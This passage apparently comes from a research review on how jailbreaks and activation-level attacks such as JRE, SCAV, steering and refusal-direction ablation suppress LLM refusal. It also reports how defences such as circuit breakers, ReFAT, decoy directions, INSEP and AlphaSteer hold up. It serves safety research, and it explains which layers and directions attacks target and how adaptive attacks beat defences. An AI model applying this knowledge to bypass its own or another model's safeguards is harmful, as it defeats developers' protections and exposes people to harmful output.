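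An exact mismatch is a weak result on its own, though. The theorem holds for any nonzero steering vector, even one too small to change a single word of the reply. A prompt could come close to the steered activation and have the same effect, a possibility that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The proof also assumes exact activations, whereas computers round them, although the researchers' search still failed on a model with heavily rounded weights. They show that a successful activation-level attack doesn't prove that a matching prompt exists, but they don't rule out prompts that produce the same behaviour.

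### What jailbreak prompts do to activations

Other researchers have started from prompts that succeed and measured what happens inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak. These "jailbreak vectors" pointed in broadly similar directions, even when the prompts had little in common. In most models, the vectors also pointed partly away from the direction that represents harmfulness.

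This result is compatible with the finding by Zou and colleagues that a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model still registered jailbroken requests as harmful. An activation can move far towards the harmless side without crossing a classifier's boundary.

To test whether the shift matters, Ball and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on the same Vicuna model and subtracted vectors for various jailbreak types. On average, only 2% of the prompts still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of equal length. When they first removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, 48% still worked, so much, but not all, of the vectors' effect came from that component. In MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference.

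The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not predict success. A jailbreak based on poems caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests to the larger Vicuna model. In Qwen 1.5, a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" caused a smaller drop but worked on 96% of requests.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, found that jailbreaks also differ in how far through a model's layers they keep looking safe. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of five models and applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the classifiers classified prompts from DeepInception and ReNeLLM as safe at every layer. They classified AutoDAN's prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last layers. The early results are less trustworthy, because the classifiers became highly accurate only from about the 10th layer.

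GCG appears to work by strengthening the model's signal for agreement while leaving its signal for refusal in place, whereas JRE and SCAV weaken the signal that marks a request as harmful. He and colleagues identified the attention heads (parallel units within each attention step) that contributed most to refusing and to agreeing. They scaled the activity of each head so that 1 was the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on safe ones. GCG's prompts left the refusal head at 1.00 but raised the agreement head from −0.02 to 0.98. DeepInception's prompts raised the agreement head to 1.00 and also cut the refusal head to 0.10.

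A conversation can keep that signal low from the start. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, which approaches a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking questions. They fed the same final reply to Llama 3 with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The more turns they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens a classifier labelled as harmful. They examined only five conversations in depth, but the pattern held in nearly all of them.

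These studies show that prompts and activation-level attacks often disturb related signals. They don't show that a model that is easy to attack through its activations is equally easy to attack with prompts, and the Llama 2 results above suggest otherwise. Mishra and colleagues found a clearer example when they compared steering with a simple trick that starts the model's reply with a particular word. The trick requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the reply. Judged by keyword matching, it succeeded on 77% to nearly 100% of harmful requests in six ordinary chat models, and steering succeeded on at least 98%. In a Llama 3 model with extra training against internal attacks, the trick never worked, while steering still succeeded on 91%.

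## What do the attacks show about safety training, and can it be defended?

JRE and SCAV both shift a model's activations along straight lines. Their success suggests that safety training teaches the model to compute a single refusal signal, and that subtracting this signal makes the model answer. Measurements at individual layers support part of this explanation, but they also show that the model can partly rebuild the signal after an attack.

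### Where the signal appears

SCAV's classifiers become accurate from about the 10th layer in Vicuna and Llama 2 but do much worse on Alpaca, which has no safety training. If the classifiers were only detecting topics such as weapons or fraud, they should do about as well on all three models, since Alpaca also processes those topics. When Xu and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups in Llama 2 after the early layers but stayed mixed in Alpaca. Safety training therefore seems to create most of the separation, although Alpaca is only one model and differs from the others in other ways too.

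The attack also works at the layers where the classifiers work. A shift at layer 10, 20 or 30 of the smaller Llama 2 model raised the success rate, but a shift at layer 0 did not. Changing a single layer rarely got past refusal on more than 90% of requests.

Li and colleagues found that JRE worked better when they weakened the safety pattern in layers closer to the output than in earlier layers, and best when they weakened it in every layer. The patterns also had larger values in later layers, perhaps partly because the activations themselves grow as each layer adds its output to a running total. SCAV concentrates on the middle layers, which is consistent with the JRE result because shifting activations there reduces the change needed in the late layers.

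### Later layers can undo a change

When Xu and colleagues changed only layer 10, P_m fell there and then rose again over the following layers, but it stayed low when they changed layers 10 to 13. If the model computed a single refusal signal once and passed it along, changing one layer should have been enough to keep P_m low. Xu and colleagues suggest that several layers model safety in related but different ways. Other researchers have seen later layers compensate for a removed component. Young (2026) calls this "self-repair" in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*.

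P_m also predicts the model's behavior only imperfectly. JRE lowered P_m much further than RepE did, yet the smaller Llama 2 model answered 76% of AdvBench requests under JRE and 90% under RepE. Across the five attacks that Xu and colleagues compared, a lower P_m still generally went with more answered requests. DeepInception and AutoDAN left P_m at around 70%, and the model answered fewer than 30% of the requests.

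The attack's success also depends on the choice of classifier. When Xu and colleagues retrained their classifiers with a penalty that favours using only a few features, the attack failed on every request. It had succeeded on nearly all of them when the classifiers could spread their weight over many features. If the classifiers that used few features were also accurate, they relied on features that distinguish harmful requests but don't control refusal.

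### A puzzle at the first layer

Li and colleagues trained a detector to recognise harmful requests using only the first layer's activations. It classified 308 of 310 test requests correctly (99.36%). But Xu and colleagues found little separation between harmful and harmless requests in the early layers. Their classifiers' accuracy was generally below 70% in the layers where they did badly.

The composition of the test set might explain the gap. Of the 310 requests, 150 were ReNeLLM prompts, which hide a harmful request in one of three kinds of task, such as continuing a story or filling in a table. None of the harmless requests had been rewritten this way, so a detector that flagged every unusual format would have classified all 150 correctly. In a plot of the first-layer activations, these prompts formed three clusters, one for each kind of task. The origin of the data doesn't explain the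 gap, because both teams took harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 write the harmless ones.

The other 160 requests are harder to explain, because the detector made at most two mistakes on them. It may have detected differences in phrasing or length between AdvBench and GPT-4's questions. Xu and colleagues' classifiers had less opportunity to do this, because the researchers placed each instruction in a chat template with a long system prompt. The last token was therefore always the same, and the request was a small part of the text before it. If Li and colleagues used bare questions, the last token would have carried more information about the wording. Testing the detector on JailEval's matched pairs, or on harmless requests rewritten by ReNeLLM, would show whether it had learned anything about harm.

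### One direction, several directions or two concepts

Arditi and colleagues needed to remove only one direction per model to suppress refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for more and, according to Young's summary, found multi-dimensional "concept cones" of refusal directions. They also found that changing the activation along one direction can alter the effect of another, even if the two are perpendicular.

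These results are compatible, because removing one direction can disable refusal even if other directions also affect it. It is less clear whether the extra directions are separate mechanisms. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, report that Wollschläger and colleagues interpret some of them that way. But the study that found a different direction for each of 11 sets of refusals also found that steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the directions change how a model refuses more than whether it does.

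Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which raises a different problem for SCAV. A safety-trained model refuses most malicious requests and answers most safe ones, so a classifier trained on the labels "malicious" and "safe" could be detecting the model's assessment of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Xu and colleagues interpret P_m as the assessment of harm, but the other two possibilities would explain the attack's success equally well.

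The boundary may also be less straight than it looks with plain requests. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts together and observed a curved boundary. They also offer a theorem that no method can perfectly erase a non-linear harmful concept while preserving harmless information. This is too strong as stated, because if an activation has two independent numbers, one encoding harm and the other encoding something harmless, deleting the first removes the harmful concept and leaves the second intact. The plot is better evidence, and it suggests that a direction found with plain requests may not work as well on disguised ones.

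Young also describes two studies of what safety training changes in a model. In one, preference optimisation taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but didn't remove that ability. In the other, safety fine-tuning made a small change to the MLP weights that affected how the model processed unsafe inputs. These findings would explain why a model can give a detailed answer as soon as an attack suppresses its refusal.

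### Strengthening the safety pattern

If subtracting JRE's safety pattern weakens refusal, adding it should strengthen refusal. Li and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts each from GCG, ReNeLLM and PAIR, an automatic method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to jailbreak another. All 150 prompts initially worked on the smaller Llama 2 model. Strengthening the pattern had the predicted effect, and only 16% of the GCG prompts, 18% of the ReNeLLM prompts and 10% of the PAIR prompts still worked.

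In the February 2024 version of the paper, strengthening the pattern stopped all 66 ReNeLLM prompts tested, but it also made both Llama 2 models refuse every harmless question in JailEval, including one about popular tourist destinations in China. Because this is a serious flaw in a defence, Li and colleagues proposed adding the pattern only when their first-layer detector flagged a request. The defence therefore depends on the detector's accuracy.

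*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the shift depend on the activation. It adds a multiple of Δh, where h is the activation and Δ is a learned matrix, instead of the same refusal vector r every time. Training makes Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for malicious ones. To keep Δh near zero for harmless prompts, the method finds directions in which harmless activations have almost no component and makes Δ act only on those.

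For example, suppose every harmless activation has the form (x, 0) and a malicious one is (3, 2). If Δ multiplies r by half the activation's second number, it adds nothing to the harmless activations and r to the malicious one. Sheng and colleagues report that their method was better than earlier steering defences at making models refuse a range of jailbreak prompts, and that it largely preserved the models' general abilities.

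Such defences suit a company that runs the model itself, but they offer little protection once someone else has the weights and controls how the model runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge they know of no effective defence against JRE in that situation.

### Defences tested on SCAV

Xu and colleagues tested SCAV against three defences that change the text given to the smaller Llama 2 model. The first adds a reminder to behave responsibly, the second adds examples of refusals, and the third paraphrases the request. The model still gave useful replies to 88% to 90% of AdvBench requests with these defences, compared with 92% without them. Paraphrasing can disrupt a jailbreak prompt that depends on careful wording, but SCAV's activation-level attack doesn't.

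Circuit breakers are a form of extra training that redirects the internal activations behind harmful output, so that the model can't continue with it. SCAV still got useful replies to 74% of AdvBench requests from a Llama 3 model with this training and 70% from a Mistral model. The figures for undefended Llama 3 and Mistral models were 82% and 84%, so the defence stopped only about four to seven more requests out of 50.

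SCAV also worked on a Llama 2 model that had gone through Eraser, a training method meant to make it unlearn harmful knowledge. Prompt-level attacks made little progress: GCG succeeded on 8% of AdvBench requests and AutoDAN on 3%, as judged by keyword matching. SCAV succeeded on 97%, and its replies scored 4.7 out of 5 for harmfulness. The training had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach with prompts without removing it. (The harmfulness score doesn't show that the information in the replies was correct.)

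### Defences against removing the refusal direction

Most of the newer defences target abliteration or its run-time equivalent, ablation. One approach removes the refusal direction repeatedly during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it. Young reports that ReFAT, an early version, cut ablation's success rate on Llama 3 from 53% to 10%. Young also describes a method that reduced attack success by about 95% by removing the direction at random during fine-tuning.

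Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal in place and mislead the attacker about where it is. Their method edits a few neurons that normally have little influence, so that harmful requests also trigger a strong signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations for harmful and harmless requests then mostly measures this decoy. For a single direction, the overlap between what the attacker removes and the real refusal direction is:

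overlap = refusal part of the measured difference / length of the whole difference

If the refusal part has length 1 and the decoy part has length 10, the overlap is about 0.1. The geometry alone doesn't show whether the model refuses, so the researchers still had to measure that. They also had to optimise the decoys, because ablation still succeeded on 72% of requests when the decoys were random.

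The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Defence | Success of plain ablation | Highest success against an adaptive attacker | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 65% | 91.6% |

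All three defences nearly stopped the plain attack, but they often failed when the attacker adapted to the defended model. The adaptive result for the decoy defence comes from a version with more varied decoys. ReFAT also made the model refuse many harmless requests, and its text quality fell sharply under the adaptive attack.

Xu and colleagues had also tested SCAV on a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers. SCAV got useful replies to 74% of requests, while plain ablation succeeded against circuit breakers on about 1%. The request sets and judges were different, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A defence that stops ablation may therefore do little against SCAV. Muhamed and colleagues' main tests of the decoys covered ablation, automated weight edits and jailbreak prompts, but not SCAV.

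INSEP, the defence introduced by Brugere and colleagues, makes the refusal direction harder to find by training the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along it. It measures their separation as:

separation = (difference between the means)² / (sum of the variances)

If the means are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 8. Moving the means to 1 apart lowers it to 0.5. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so refusal must depend on something other than the difference in means. To the extent that this works, the simple linear signal is a product of ordinary safety training, and refusal can exist without it.

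Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using four attacks that edit the model's weights and one that supplies the opening of its reply. Their overall score rises with resistance to the attacks and falls with incoherence, evasion, over-refusal and lost knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.80, the next-best defence 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, plain ablation gave a harm score of 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defence.

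ReFAT did much worse in Brugere and colleagues' tests than in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, with a harm score of 0.73 on the same Qwen model. This may be because Brugere's team retrained every defence with its default settings, whereas Muhamed's team used a released Llama 3 version. Each team reported good results for the defence it introduced, so a comparison by a third team would be useful.

The tests of INSEP covered five attacks, but not SCAV. INSEP reduces separation along the difference between the means, but SCAV's classifier can use any direction, so these results don't show whether INSEP would stop it. Brugere and colleagues also didn't test attacks that optimise a new direction on the defended model, and their attack prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training data.

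### Are newer models harder to edit?

Developers may be making refusal more robust even without these defences. In November 2026, Young tested this by comparing older and newer releases in five pairs of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied the same methods for removing refusal to both models in each pair, with the same search budget, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

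After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. Only OLMo's increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came from a set of requests for malicious code, and on public test sets the newer Gemma refused less than its predecessor. A method that doesn't rely on a refusal direction gave a wider range, from 26 points below to 34 points above.

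Young did not test why some models resisted more. Their training may spread refusal over more directions, their later layers may compensate better for the edit, or their architecture may make the edit less effective. The audit used a fixed search budget, so it doesn't show how much refusal would remain if an attacker searched longer.
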